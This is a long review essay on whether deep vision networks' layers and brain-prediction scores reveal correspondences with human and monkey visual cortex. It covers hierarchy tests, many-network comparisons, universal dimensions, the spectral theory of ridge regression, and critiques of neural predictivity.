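Claims that vision networks correspond to the brain rely heavily on layer order. The argument is that if early layers predict early visual areas and late layers predict late ones, the network processes images in the same stages as the brain. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether accurate prediction of V1 to V4 requires such stages.

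A hierarchy of visual areas can mean three things. In a compositional hierarchy, later areas need more processing steps than earlier ones. In an entailment hierarchy, computing the features for a later area requires the features for an earlier one, so a model that predicts V4 well should contain what is needed to predict V1. In an integration hierarchy, later areas combine information from a larger part of the image.

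One study used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) to compare three models of four visual areas in the brain. The first was the object-recognition network AlexNet, with only the readout fitted to brain responses. The second was a single-branch version of GNet, trained to predict the responses of all four areas together. The third was a multi-branch GNet, with a separately trained network for each area. Every readout could draw on all the layers of its network.

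On average, the single-branch GNet predicted 80% of voxels better than AlexNet did, both for held-out photographs and for artificial images such as gratings and noise. The multi-branch GNet was about as accurate as the single-branch one in V1 to V3, but in V4 it predicted 68% of voxels better. In control analyses that equalised the models' capacity, neither design had a clear advantage.

St-Yves and colleagues tested for a compositional hierarchy by measuring how much of the prediction came only from the lower half of each network's layers. In AlexNet and the single-branch GNet, this share fell from roughly 60% in V1 to 30% in V4, as expected under the usual account. In the multi-branch GNet, it stayed at about 75% from V1 to V3 and exceeded 90% in V4.

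The entailment test froze the features learned for one brain area and fitted new readouts to predict the other areas. An index of 1 means that features learned for later areas also predict earlier ones, but not the reverse. An index of 0 means there is no such asymmetry. AlexNet scored 1.0, the single-branch GNet 0.9 and the multi-branch GNet 0.3. All three models showed an integration hierarchy.

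A network can therefore predict activity in V1 to V4 as well as any in the study without computing their representations in sequence. The researchers suggest that the order appears so reliably in single-branch networks, such as AlexNet, because units in deeper layers receive input from a larger part of the image, as do neurons in later visual areas. Deep layers may match late areas for this reason alone, and the other forms of hierarchy would then follow from the architecture.

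St-Yves and colleagues showed that the brain data do not require a hierarchical model, but defenders of the layer maps can fairly reply that this conclusion is about the brain and about prediction. A researcher who maps CLIP wants to describe an existing network, which may well be hierarchical even if another accurate model is not. The 2023 study even supports this use of the method, because the layer analysis found order in AlexNet and none in the multi-branch GNet, and the two networks do differ in this respect. A serial architecture also cannot by itself explain the slopes from FactorTopy, which range from 0.08 to 0.53 among transformers that all process images layer by layer.

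In CLIP, the information that predicts V1 is easiest to read from earlier layers, and the information that predicts EBA is easiest to read from later ones. Two different methods agree on this general pattern. They disagree for MAE and SAM, so the order in those networks may depend as much on the mapping method as on the network. Even a stable order would not show that CLIP's middle layers compute what the brain's middle areas compute, since a match in feature complexity or in the size of the image region each unit responds to could produce the same map.

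## Comparisons of many networks on the same brain data

A good score for predicting the FFA is evidence that a network has a face feature only if networks without one tend to score worse. Suppose 90% of networks with a face feature reach a certain score, and 80% of networks without one do too. A researcher who was 50% confident that a network had a face feature should be only 53% confident after seeing it reach that score, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. If only 10% of networks without the feature reached the score, the same result would justify 90% confidence.

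The real percentages are unknown, but researchers get some idea of them by running many networks on the same brain recordings and checking whether networks with known differences get different scores.

### Better recognition and better prediction

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also predicted the responses of neurons in monkey IT better. If this relation held in general, a high IT score would be a sign that a network had learned features suited to recognising objects.

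Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine object-recognition networks in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.2 and 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). AlexNet, the least accurate, left the correct label out of its top five predictions for 20.9% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 4.9% for the most accurate network.

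The brain data came from 24 volunteers who viewed 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places in an fMRI scanner. Storrs and colleagues used RSA to compare each network with the human counterpart of IT. They tested every network with random weights and again after training, each time with and without a fit to the brain data. For the fit, they reduced each layer to 100 principal components, the weighted sums of its units that vary most across images. They gave each component its own weight, then weighted the layers, and tested the result on pictures and people left out of the fit.

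Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124%. Once trained and fitted, all nine networks predicted the brain data equally well. AlexNet's recognition error rate was more than four times that of the best network, so better recognition did not bring better prediction within this group. The 2014 relation between recognition and prediction may level off once networks are strong enough.

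The large gain from fitting suggests that networks can have the right features in the wrong proportions. For example, network A might have 90 units for vertical edges and 10 for horizontal ones, while network B has 50 of each. If two images differ by 1 in the response of every horizontal unit and in nothing else, the squared distance between them is 10 in A and 50 in B. An unfitted comparison counts this as a difference between the networks. A fit can multiply A's horizontal responses by √5 and its vertical responses by √(5/9), after which A produces the same distances as B. A high fitted score therefore shows at most that the network has suitable features. The unfitted score is needed to judge whether those features are as prominent in the network as in the brain.

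Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' common design, a deep stack of filters that each cover a small part of the image, matters more than their differences. However, all nine were also trained on the same task with almost the same images, which could explain their similar results equally well. The test used only 62 pictures, so it may also have missed small differences between the networks.

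Conwell and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 150 networks to study how a network's design and training affect its match to high-level visual cortex. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) reuse most of these networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They cite the survey as one of several studies in which training images and task often mattered more than architecture or size when other factors were equal.

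### Changing one factor at a time

The condition "once other factors were equal" is hard to meet with ready-made networks. For example, CLIP predicts the FFA better than SAM, but the two were trained on different tasks and different images, and either could be the reason. If researchers train two networks that differ only in their training images, a difference in score must come from the images or from chance variation between training runs.

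Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight variants of DINOv3 from scratch and used ridge regression to predict the fMRI responses of the eight NSD participants. The table gives raw correlations between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels.

| Factor | Networks compared | Average correlation |
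|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | One network with 7 billion parameters, before and after training on 1.7 billion photographs | 0.03 before, 0.09 after |
| Size | Four networks with 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, trained on the same photographs | 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107 |
| Type of image | Three networks with 300 million parameters, trained on 10 million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells | Highest for everyday photographs |

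The averages are low partly because they include regions far from visual cortex, such as the prefrontal cortex. The best voxel reached 0.45. The network with 7 billion parameters scores below the smallest one, and the paper does not explain why, so the figures in different rows may not be comparable.

Training had a much larger effect than size, the only other factor for which the paper gives averages. Training roughly tripled the correlation, from 0.03 to 0.09, while a fiftyfold increase in size added only 0.011. A third of the final score was therefore present before any training. The score reached half its final value, or 0.045, after about 2% of training, but by then the network had made only a quarter of its total gain.

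Raugel and colleagues also found that the network came to predict V1 and V2 early in training and prefrontal regions much later. Across regions, the training time needed to reach half the final score correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. Increasing network size improved predictions of high-level regions across the whole range of sizes, but in V1 and V2 only the step up from the smallest networks helped. Two networks with almost the same average score can therefore have different scores in the regions where researchers most want to interpret them.

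An alternative explanation for the effect of size is that bigger layers give a ridge readout more activations to combine, which might by itself improve its predictions. The networks with 21 million and 86 million parameters both have 12 layers, so the larger one must have bigger layers.

The comparison of image types is the most useful one for interpreting networks. Networks trained on everyday photographs gave the best predictions in most regions, including V1, and Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because such photographs resemble what people see. But the NSD test images are also everyday photographs. A network trained on satellite images is therefore tested on a kind of picture that was not in its training data, which could lower its score even if resemblance to human experience did not matter.

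Training also raised the brain scores of the networks trained only on satellite images or only on images of cells. The network trained on cells could not have learned about faces, kitchens or dogs, yet it got better at predicting how people's brains respond to photographs of them. So a rise in brain score during training is weak evidence that a network has learned about the objects in the test photographs.

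A controlled study like this shows what raises the score but not which features in the layer are responsible, so the content claim remains about as uncertain as before. Raugel and colleagues also trained only one network per condition. Without repeated runs from different random starting weights, it is hard to say how much of a difference such as 0.105 versus 0.107 is due to chance. They also note that the results may not extend beyond the DINOv3 family.

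### Good predictors that are not trained vision networks

Some successful predictors of visual cortex differ from ordinary vision networks much more than DINOv3's variants differ from one another. One of them, MPNet, is a language model that was trained only on text and never receives the image. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used MPNet to convert each written caption of the NSD's photographs into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then fitted a linear readout from the embeddings to the brain responses of people who had seen the photographs but not the captions.

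The embeddings predicted responses across much of the visual system. Their accuracy approached the agreement between participants, which Doerig and colleagues measured by correlating each person's responses with the average of the other seven. The readout also reproduced the known preferences of visual areas when given new sentences. In the FFA and other person-selective areas, it predicted stronger responses to five sentences about people than to five about places, and in place-selective areas it predicted the opposite.

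This result is compatible with a content claim, because a caption such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera" carries information about a person, and so does its embedding. The result is much harder to reconcile with a correspondence claim. MPNet has no stage that detects edges, no units that cover part of an image and no training on pictures, so it can't have computed the scene's content the way visual cortex does. The people who wrote the captions had already identified that content by looking at the images.

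Doerig and colleagues did use the scores to learn something about the embeddings, by comparing different ways of encoding the same captions. They used RSA without a fit for this. Embeddings of full captions matched high-level visual areas better than:

- lists of the object categories in the photograph
- embeddings of only the nouns or only the verbs
- averages of the embeddings of the separate words.

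Since the last alternative contains every word of the caption, the advantage must come from how the model combines the words. Embeddings of scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those of the originals, so word order contributed little. These comparisons hold almost everything constant, so they support a specific conclusion that a single high score could not.

A second unusual predictor does process images but has no learned weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent write a program that turns an image into numbers, with no training of the program allowed. After each version, a fixed procedure fitted a ridge readout to fMRI recordings from five people and returned the score, and the agent then revised its code. After 600 rounds, the best program had 865 lines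 and produced 9,996 features from 14 computations. The features include the strength of edges at different angles, colour contrast, the curvature of contours, and shapes suggested by shading, such as pits, ridges and bumps.

Mehta and colleagues then froze the program and tested it on the NSD, which the agent had not used, fitting a new readout for each of four participants. The program matched AlexNet in early visual cortex. In ventral visual cortex, which includes the regions for faces and places, it reached a correlation of 0.317, compared with 0.391 for AlexNet and 0.256 for the best of seven older hand-designed models. Squaring the correlations suggests that the program explains about two-thirds as much variance there as AlexNet does.

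The program is a good test case for the content claim because its 14 computations are known, and none of them is a face detector. In the recordings used for the search, a readout for the FFA still correlated at 0.53 with the region's average response to held-out images, and the images with the highest predicted responses showed faces and people. An image that Mehta and colleagues generated to maximise the predicted FFA response showed a central skin-coloured blob. They caution that such images do not show that the model represents faces or scenes as categories.

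A researcher who applied the usual reasoning without reading this program's code would have taken both the FFA score and the top-ranked photographs as evidence of a face feature. Several of the applied studies offer the same kind of evidence for trained networks. Whether the program "carries information about faces" depends on the definition. Its features can help find faces among ordinary photographs, where skin colours and round outlines are useful clues, but might fail on images where those clues are absent or misleading.

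Knowing the features is also not enough to tell which of them the brain prediction depends on. Mehta and colleagues removed each computation in turn and refitted the readout. Depending on the area, 88% to 96% of the squared correlation was not unique to any one computation. In the FFA, the largest unique contribution was 4.9%, from correlations between feature maps. The computations overlap so much that when one is removed, the readout can replace most of what it provided by combining the others.

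AlexNet scores higher than the program in ventral cortex. Defenders of brain-based interpretation could argue that simple image statistics explain the first 0.317 of AlexNet's score and knowledge of objects explains the rest. Treating the program as a baseline and interpreting only the part of a network's score that exceeds it would be a clear improvement on interpreting the whole score, but it would not show that the remainder comes from objects. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gap to the program's lack of deep, many-layered processing, and a deep network could gain from more complex shapes and textures as well as from object categories. AlexNet's score in ventral cortex is also not the best available.

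### What networks with similar scores have in common

Different networks may predict the brain equally well because they have learned some of the same features, and their predictions depend on those features. Near-equal scores can therefore be informative, although so far they have looked like a weakness of the method.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this idea on several groups of networks. One group had 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Another had 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet pictures. A third had nine networks with the same architecture but different training tasks, such as classifying objects, detecting how far an image has been rotated, and solving jigsaw puzzles made from images.

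The dimensions in this study are the principal components of each network layer, and each dimension has two scores. Its universality is the median accuracy with which the other networks in the group predict it. Its brain similarity is the average accuracy with which fMRI responses predict it, across eight NSD participants and 872 images. Both scores are correlations from cross-validated ridge regression. For brain similarity, the regression predicts the network dimension from brain responses, the reverse of an encoding model.

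Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and unrelated to the brain recordings. A few scored high on both. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 for the networks that differed in starting weights, 0.65 for those that differed in architecture and 0.68 for those that differed in task. Very few dimensions had high brain similarity but low universality, the combination expected of features that only one kind of network shares with the brain.

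Dimensions that vary strongly across images tend to be universal, which could explain part of this relation. When Chen and Bonner controlled for the dimensions' rank by variance, the correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32 but remained significant. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, because any set of random filters picks up some regularities of natural images. Those dimensions had much lower brain similarity than the universal dimensions of trained networks.

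In a separate analysis, Chen and Bonner kept only the 10 or 5 most universal dimensions of each network and compared them with visual cortex using RSA. The scores of the trained networks did not fall, and on average they rose slightly. This is less surprising given that strongly varying dimensions count for more in RSA. One dimension with a standard deviation of 10 affects the squared distances as much as 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. Universal dimensions are mostly among the strongly varying ones, so they would dominate the score even if the other dimensions were kept. The analysis does not show that ten dimensions would be enough for a fitted encoding model, which can amplify weakly varying dimensions.

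Mahner and colleagues asked what universal dimensions represent, using 162 networks and 22,248 pictures of objects from 1,854 categories. For each network, they calculated the similarity between its responses to every two pictures, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a non-negative number for how strongly the picture expresses it. They then matched the dimensions one to one between every two networks, and scored each dimension's universality by its average similarity to its matches, after correcting for chance.

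The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same network agree only to a median of 0.84, so the highest possible score is below 1. Even allowing for this, the most universal dimensions are far from identical across networks.

People recruited online looked at the top 64 pictures for 1,059 of the dimensions and said whether the pictures shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance. Universal dimensions thus tend to be ones people can name, such as animals, food or household objects.

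To test how universality relates to the brain, Mahner and colleagues used electrode recordings from the IT of two macaques that had viewed the same pictures. They kept 298 reliable recording sites and fitted a ridge readout from each network's 50 dimensions. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. When they split each network's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal, the more universal half predicted IT significantly better.

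The correlation across networks has the same weakness as any ranking of ready-made networks. Twenty-five of the networks each learned one narrow visual task, such as removing noise from images, and as a group they had low universality. If they also predict IT poorly, they may account for much of the correlation. The split into halves avoids this problem because it compares dimensions within the same network.

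Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture on universality among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet task. They also found no relation between universality and the number of parameters or accuracy on ImageNet. But within the narrow-task group, networks trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric or low-level tasks.

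On this reading, a good brain score suggests that a network has learned the dimensions that most well-trained vision networks learn, many of which concern recognisable kinds of object. This is a modest claim about what the network represents, and researchers can make it without brain data by comparing the network with other networks.

The score is much less informative about how a network differs from others. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a dimension's universality and its importance for the network's own similarity structure. Model-specific dimensions affect how a network groups images as much as universal ones do, but they contribute less to predicting IT. Someone who wants to know why CLIP behaves differently from DINOv3 is probably interested in the model-specific dimensions.

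Universality also depends on the networks in the comparison. Chen and Bonner note that if researchers trained a set of networks to count the red pixels in an image, that useless feature would be universal within the set. Most networks in both studies learned from similar collections of photographs. In a preliminary analysis of networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places, Chen and Bonner still found shared dimensions that resembled the brain most, but they regard the role of training images as an open question. Their conclusion also allows for real differences between networks, since many dimensions had intermediate scores on both measures.

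### Whether different measures favour the same networks

A composite benchmark such as Brain-Score is easiest to interpret if its component benchmarks rank the same networks highly. Otherwise, a network's overall rank depends on which components the designers chose to include.

Mahner and colleagues found some evidence that neural and behavioural measures agree. Besides the IT recordings, they used 4.6 million human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted these judgments better, with a correlation of 0.76. The universal half of a network's dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and the model-specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

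It would be easy to infer that the networks with the best IT scores also predict human judgments best. The two correlations do not guarantee this. If universality correlates at 0.74 with the IT score and at 0.76 with the behavioural score, the lowest possible correlation between the two scores is

0.74 × 0.76 − √((1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.76²)) = 0.13

The actual value is probably much higher, but it has to be measured directly.

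Mahner and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment on nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments. The extra training raised the networks' average accuracy on the odd-one-out task from 48% to 58%. It also improved their prediction of monkey IT neurons, though by a smaller amount, raising the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.40. Universality rose in eight of the nine networks.

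Measures based on the same brain data can disagree more sharply. Raugel and colleagues computed two scores for the order of DINOv3's layers, besides the usual encoding score. The spatial score is the correlation between a brain region's distance from V1 and the depth of the layer that best predicts the region's activity. The temporal score measures whether deeper layers match later responses in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. All three scores improved with training and were higher for larger networks and for those trained on everyday photographs. Before training, however, the encoding score was already positive while the other two were negative, meaning the deepest layers matched the earliest and lowest-level brain responses.

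Mahner and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that vision networks rely more on texture, and less on shape, than people do. Their own behavioural test is based on judgments of which objects seem alike. A network could do well on it by using texture, since animals differ from tools in both texture and shape. Agreement between IT scores and similarity judgments on ordinary photographs therefore does not show that a network uses texture as people do. Testing that would require pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin.

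## What a fitted linear map can and cannot detect

Some of the ambiguity in these scores comes from linear regression itself and would remain even with noise-free brain data and any number of networks to compare.

### Remixing a layer's units

Let X be the table of a layer's activations, and let a readout with weights w predict a voxel's responses as Xw. Now replace every unit with a weighted sum of all the units, in a reversible way. The new table is XA, where A is an invertible matrix, and the weights A⁻¹w give the same predictions as before:

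(XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw

A linear map can therefore produce the same set of predictions from either layer. Regression without a penalty picks the one with the smallest squared error on the training images, so it picks the same one from both layers and gives the same predictions for new images.

For example, suppose one layer has a unit f that responds to faces and a unit h that responds to houses, and a voxel's response is 3f + h. A second layer has the units u = f + h and v = f + 2h, so the same response equals 5u − 2v. A linear map can predict the voxel perfectly from either layer, but the second layer has no face unit and no house unit. The map from the second layer puts its largest weight on u, which responds equally to faces and houses, although the voxel responds three times as strongly to faces as to houses.

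Unpenalised regression therefore cannot identify the network's own units or weighted sums of units. This assumes more training images than units. With fewer images, no single set of weights fits best, and software usually returns the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. That choice depends on how strongly each unit varies, so an arbitrary remix of the units can change the predictions.

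Ridge regression has the same sensitivity but remains blind to rotations, which are remixes that preserve all distances and angles between response patterns. The two mixed units that illustrated the feature fallacy were a rotation of the original pair. The same holds for a whole layer, because ridge predictions depend on the layer only through the inner products between the response patterns to different images. For a rotation, AAᵀ = I, and so

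(XA)(XA)ᵀ = XAAᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Ridge regression can thus detect how strongly a direction in the layer varies, but not whether that direction is a unit.

A stricter mapping, such as pairing each unit with one neuron, would prevent remixing. However, *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) explains that because individuals differ, a one-to-one match between a single network and several animals is likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the network's quality. Linear maps accommodate those differences. The paper also reports the concern that this flexibility makes them worse at distinguishing the brain's mechanism from other mechanisms, which has led some researchers to propose stricter maps.

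### A strong feature and a weak one

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, a with variance 100 and b with variance 1, so a accounts for about 99% of the layer's variance. If a voxel's noise-free response equals b, unpenalised regression assigns a weight of 1 to b and 0 to a, and predicts the response perfectly. Ridge regression shrinks the weight on b, but the correlation between predicted and actual responses is still 1 because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

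The layer thus predicts the voxel perfectly, even though 99% of the layer's variance has no counterpart in the voxel. To find out how much of the layer has a counterpart in the brain, researchers have to predict the layer's activity from brain activity.

Now consider a voxel that follows both features equally once they are on the same scale, so that its response is a/10 + b. The researcher has 100 training images and sets the ridge penalty λ to 100. Because the features are uncorrelated, ridge regression shrinks each one separately. It keeps a fraction equal to the feature's sum of squares divided by that sum plus λ:

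- for a, 10,000 / (10,000 + 100) = 0.99
- for b, 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.50

The prediction is therefore 0.99 × a/10 + 0.50 × b, which correlates with the true response at 0.95. The squared error is (0.01² + 0.50²)/2 = 0.125 of the voxel's variance, so the readout explains 87.5%. Squaring the correlation gives a slightly higher 90%, because shrinking the whole prediction doesn't change its correlation with the true response.

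The readout loses half of b's contribution, yet few researchers would suspect a problem from a correlation of 0.95. The two features matter equally to the voxel, so the readout captures one better than the other only because it is stronger in the layer. Standardising each unit before the fit does not generally solve this, because a feature spread over many units still varies more in total than one confined to a few.

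### How the error depends on the layer's geometry

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, extend this kind of calculation to layers with any number of features. They describe a layer by its principal components. Each component has an eigenvalue sᵢ, which is the layer's variance along it, and an alignment Wᵢ, which is the share of the brain responses' variance that lies along it. The expected error, as a fraction of the variance in the brain responses, is

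E = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ, with Eᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(p sᵢ + κ)²]

where p is the number of training images. The other two quantities depend on the eigenvalues, p and the penalty λ:

κ = λ + κ Σᵢ sᵢ / (p sᵢ + κ)

γ = Σᵢ p sᵢ² / (p sᵢ + κ)²

κ is the effective penalty, and γ is a further correction for the limited number of images. Setting κ to 100 and γ to 0 gives the result of the two-feature example. Eᵢ is then almost zero for a and (100/200)² = 0.25 for b. Each feature accounts for half of the voxel's variance, so the error is 0.125. Solving the full equations gives κ = 101.5, γ = 0.012 and an error of 0.129. The results differ because two features that are uncorrelated overall will usually correlate slightly in any set of 100 images.

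The formula also implies that if a layer has more components than there are training images, κ stays above zero even when λ is practically zero. A shortage of images therefore acts as a penalty in itself, making the fit favour the layer's strong components.

When a layer has more units than the experiment has images, its components can usually reproduce any pattern of responses across those images, so the alignments add up to 1 whether or not the network is trained. Layers differ in whether the brain responses lie along their strong components, which the readout learns quickly, or along their weak ones, which it learns slowly.

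Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using recordings from monkey neurons. The V1 and V2 neurons had responded to 135 textures, and the V4 and IT neurons to 3,200 pictures of objects. With 60% of the images used for fitting, the formula closely predicted the measured errors, with an R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2.

Since eigenvalues and alignment enter the formula separately, the researchers could calculate the error a layer would have with its own eigenvalues and another layer's alignment. They did this for a trained and an untrained version of ResNet-50, an object-recognition network. The trained version predicted IT better mainly because of its alignment. Across all 32 networks, alignment also accounted for late layers' advantage in predicting IT, whereas eigenvalues accounted for most of early layers' advantage in predicting V1.

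This is fairly good news for people who interpret networks by their brain scores. Training changes which differences between images dominate a layer, bringing them closer to the differences that IT neurons respond to. But a component is a pattern across images, and rotating the layer's units doesn't change it, so alignment is evidence about the layer's overall geometry, not about any unit or nameable feature.

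#### Equal errors from different layers

Very different layers can have the same error. The table compares the layer with variances of 100 and 1 (the uneven layer) with an even layer in which a and b both have a variance of 1.83. The voxel still follows the two standardised features equally, and λ is still 100. The errors come from the simple calculation, with κ = λ and γ = 0.

| Training images | Error of the uneven layer | Error of the even layer |
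|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 71% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.41% | 0.27% |

At 100 images, the two layers tie. The fit from the uneven layer recovers almost all of *a* and half of *b*, while the fit from the even layer recovers 65% of each. Correlation would separate them, at 0.95 for the uneven layer and 1.00 for the even one, but it produces ties in other cases, such as the voxel that follows only *b*.

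The ranking also depends on the number of images. The uneven layer scores higher with few images because the readout learns its strong feature quickly, but the even layer overtakes it as the number grows because the even layer has no very weak feature. Canatar and colleagues warn that real rankings may likewise depend on how researchers divide the images between training and testing.

"A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment" proposes two measures to distinguish layers with the same total error. If eᵢ is the error along component i, the radius is R = √(Σ eᵢ²) and the dimension is D = (Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ². The total error equals R√D. At 100 images, nearly all of the uneven layer's error lies along one component, so D is about 1 and R is 0.125. The even layer's error is split equally between two components, so D is 2 and R is 0.088.

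Similarly, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool a network) predicted neurons in V2, V4 and IT about as well as the standard version. But its errors were concentrated on fewer components, so the two networks reached similar scores in different ways.

Canatar and colleagues found less variety among networks with equal errors than they had expected. They also note that their V1 and V2 datasets were small, and the theory treats brain responses as noise-free. Their results show that networks with the same error score can differ in geometry, but not how often those differences are large.

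### The dispute over dimensionality

One proposed explanation of high brain scores depends only on the eigenvalues. A layer's effective dimensionality is

(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

which equals d if the layer has d equally strong components. It is 1.02 for the uneven layer and 2 for the even one. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks with a higher effective dimensionality tended to predict held-out responses better, both for neurons in monkeys and for fMRI in humans. This surprised them, because a popular view holds that good networks compress images into few dimensions.

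Elmoznino and Bonner suggest that the dimensionality of a network's representations may explain its match to visual cortex better than the details of its training task. This would weaken most interpretations of brain scores. If a layer scores well in the FFA mainly because it has many strong components of all kinds, we can infer little about faces from its score. However, the networks with high-dimensional representations were also better at learning new categories of images, so high dimensionality is not just an artefact of the regression.

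The spectral theory implies that dimensionality cannot be the whole explanation, because extra dimensions help only if the brain responses lie along them. Adding strong components unrelated to the brain responses raises a layer's dimensionality, but it also raises κ, and with it the error, because the readout must estimate more weights from the same images.

Canatar and colleagues found that effective dimensionality did not correlate well with prediction error in their own datasets. The comparison of trained and untrained versions of ResNet-50 is more direct evidence. The untrained network predicted IT worse, and its eigenvalues fell off much faster. But exchanging the two networks' eigenvalues made no appreciable difference to the error, whereas exchanging their alignments did.

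The position paper *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* cites further studies of human visual and auditory cortex in which dimensionality did not explain the scores. One of its four authors, Jenelle Feather, also co-wrote the spectral theory, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Both sets of findings could be right. If the networks in a collection have similar alignment, differences in their scores will mostly follow their eigenvalues, and dimensionality will seem to determine how well a network scores. It will seem less important in a collection where alignment varies a lot. Researchers should therefore check whether the networks have similar eigenvalues before attributing one network's advantage to a particular feature.

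### Weak features that a network depends on

A network does not always devote most of its activity to what it needs most, so the strong components that ridge regression favours are not necessarily the ones most worth finding. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example.

One example uses small networks with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The first output should match the value of a single input, which is easy to learn. The second should indicate whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, which is hard because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The networks learn both tasks perfectly, even on inputs held out of training. In the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, although each fully determines one output.

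Lampinen and colleagues trace the difference to two main causes. First, networks tend to learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier account for more of the variance. Training a network on the hard task before the easy one narrows the gap. Second, the hard feature can be computed in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

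The imbalance can make comparisons between networks misleading. With RSA, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

An encoding model's fit depends on the variance of both the network's features and the brain responses. Ridge regression shrinks network features more when they have less variance. If an easy feature and a hard one each occupied a single direction, and the easy one had ten times the variance, a penalty that kept 90% of the easy feature would keep only 47% of the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues note that unpenalised regression avoids this in principle, but that noise in the representation still distorts weak signals most.

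On the brain side, the score gives more weight to features that drive more of the variance in the voxels. Suppose a hard feature accounts for 5% of the signal variance in every voxel of an area. A network without that feature could still explain the other 95%, which corresponds to a noise-corrected correlation of 0.97. Few researchers would take the missing 0.03 as a sign that the network lacked something essential.

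In the hard task, the four inputs determine whether their sum is odd. But if they are independent and each is equally often 0 or 1, no weighted sum of them correlates with the answer, so a linear readout of the inputs would fail completely on a voxel that followed this feature. A low score can therefore mean that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Lampinen and colleagues mention an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a computer performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them.

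These networks are tiny and their tasks are artificial. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, and cite related findings in larger vision models trained on more natural images, but the 50% and 5% figures may not carry over. They also stress that the strong features are real and affect the network's output. A brain comparison that picks up a strong feature may well be right about it, but it doesn't show that the features it misses are unimportant, so a claim about which features a network uses cannot rest on how much variance each one explains.

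### The charge that the field has optimised a proxy

In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) use such problems to argue against the whole research programme. Neuroscientists have no agreed definition of a good model of the brain. According to the paper, the field avoided this question by adopting neural predictivity as a proxy and then overfitted to it. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that selecting networks by regression scores has mostly led the field to rediscover general properties of linear regression.

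Another version of the paper, *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, proposes a somewhat milder remedy. It calls the method overused and recommends a more pluralistic approach.

#### The grid-cell case

The 2024 paper opens with a failure in which the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit. This description fits a case in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022). The case is about navigation, not vision, but its predictivity score is also the correlation between measured responses and those predicted by a linear regression.

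The circuit includes grid cells, neurons in a brain area called the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells fall into separate groups, called modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Successive spacings differ by a factor of roughly 1.4. Several earlier papers had claimed that networks develop grid cells when they learn path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements.

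Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks on this task. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed even one unit that resembled a grid cell. Such units appeared only when the programmer made the target outputs a central bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. When the targets varied in size and number of bumps, as the brain's place cells do, the networks still tracked position well but developed no grid cells. Almost all networks that developed grid patterns had only one grid spacing, and the bump width the programmer chose determined that spacing.

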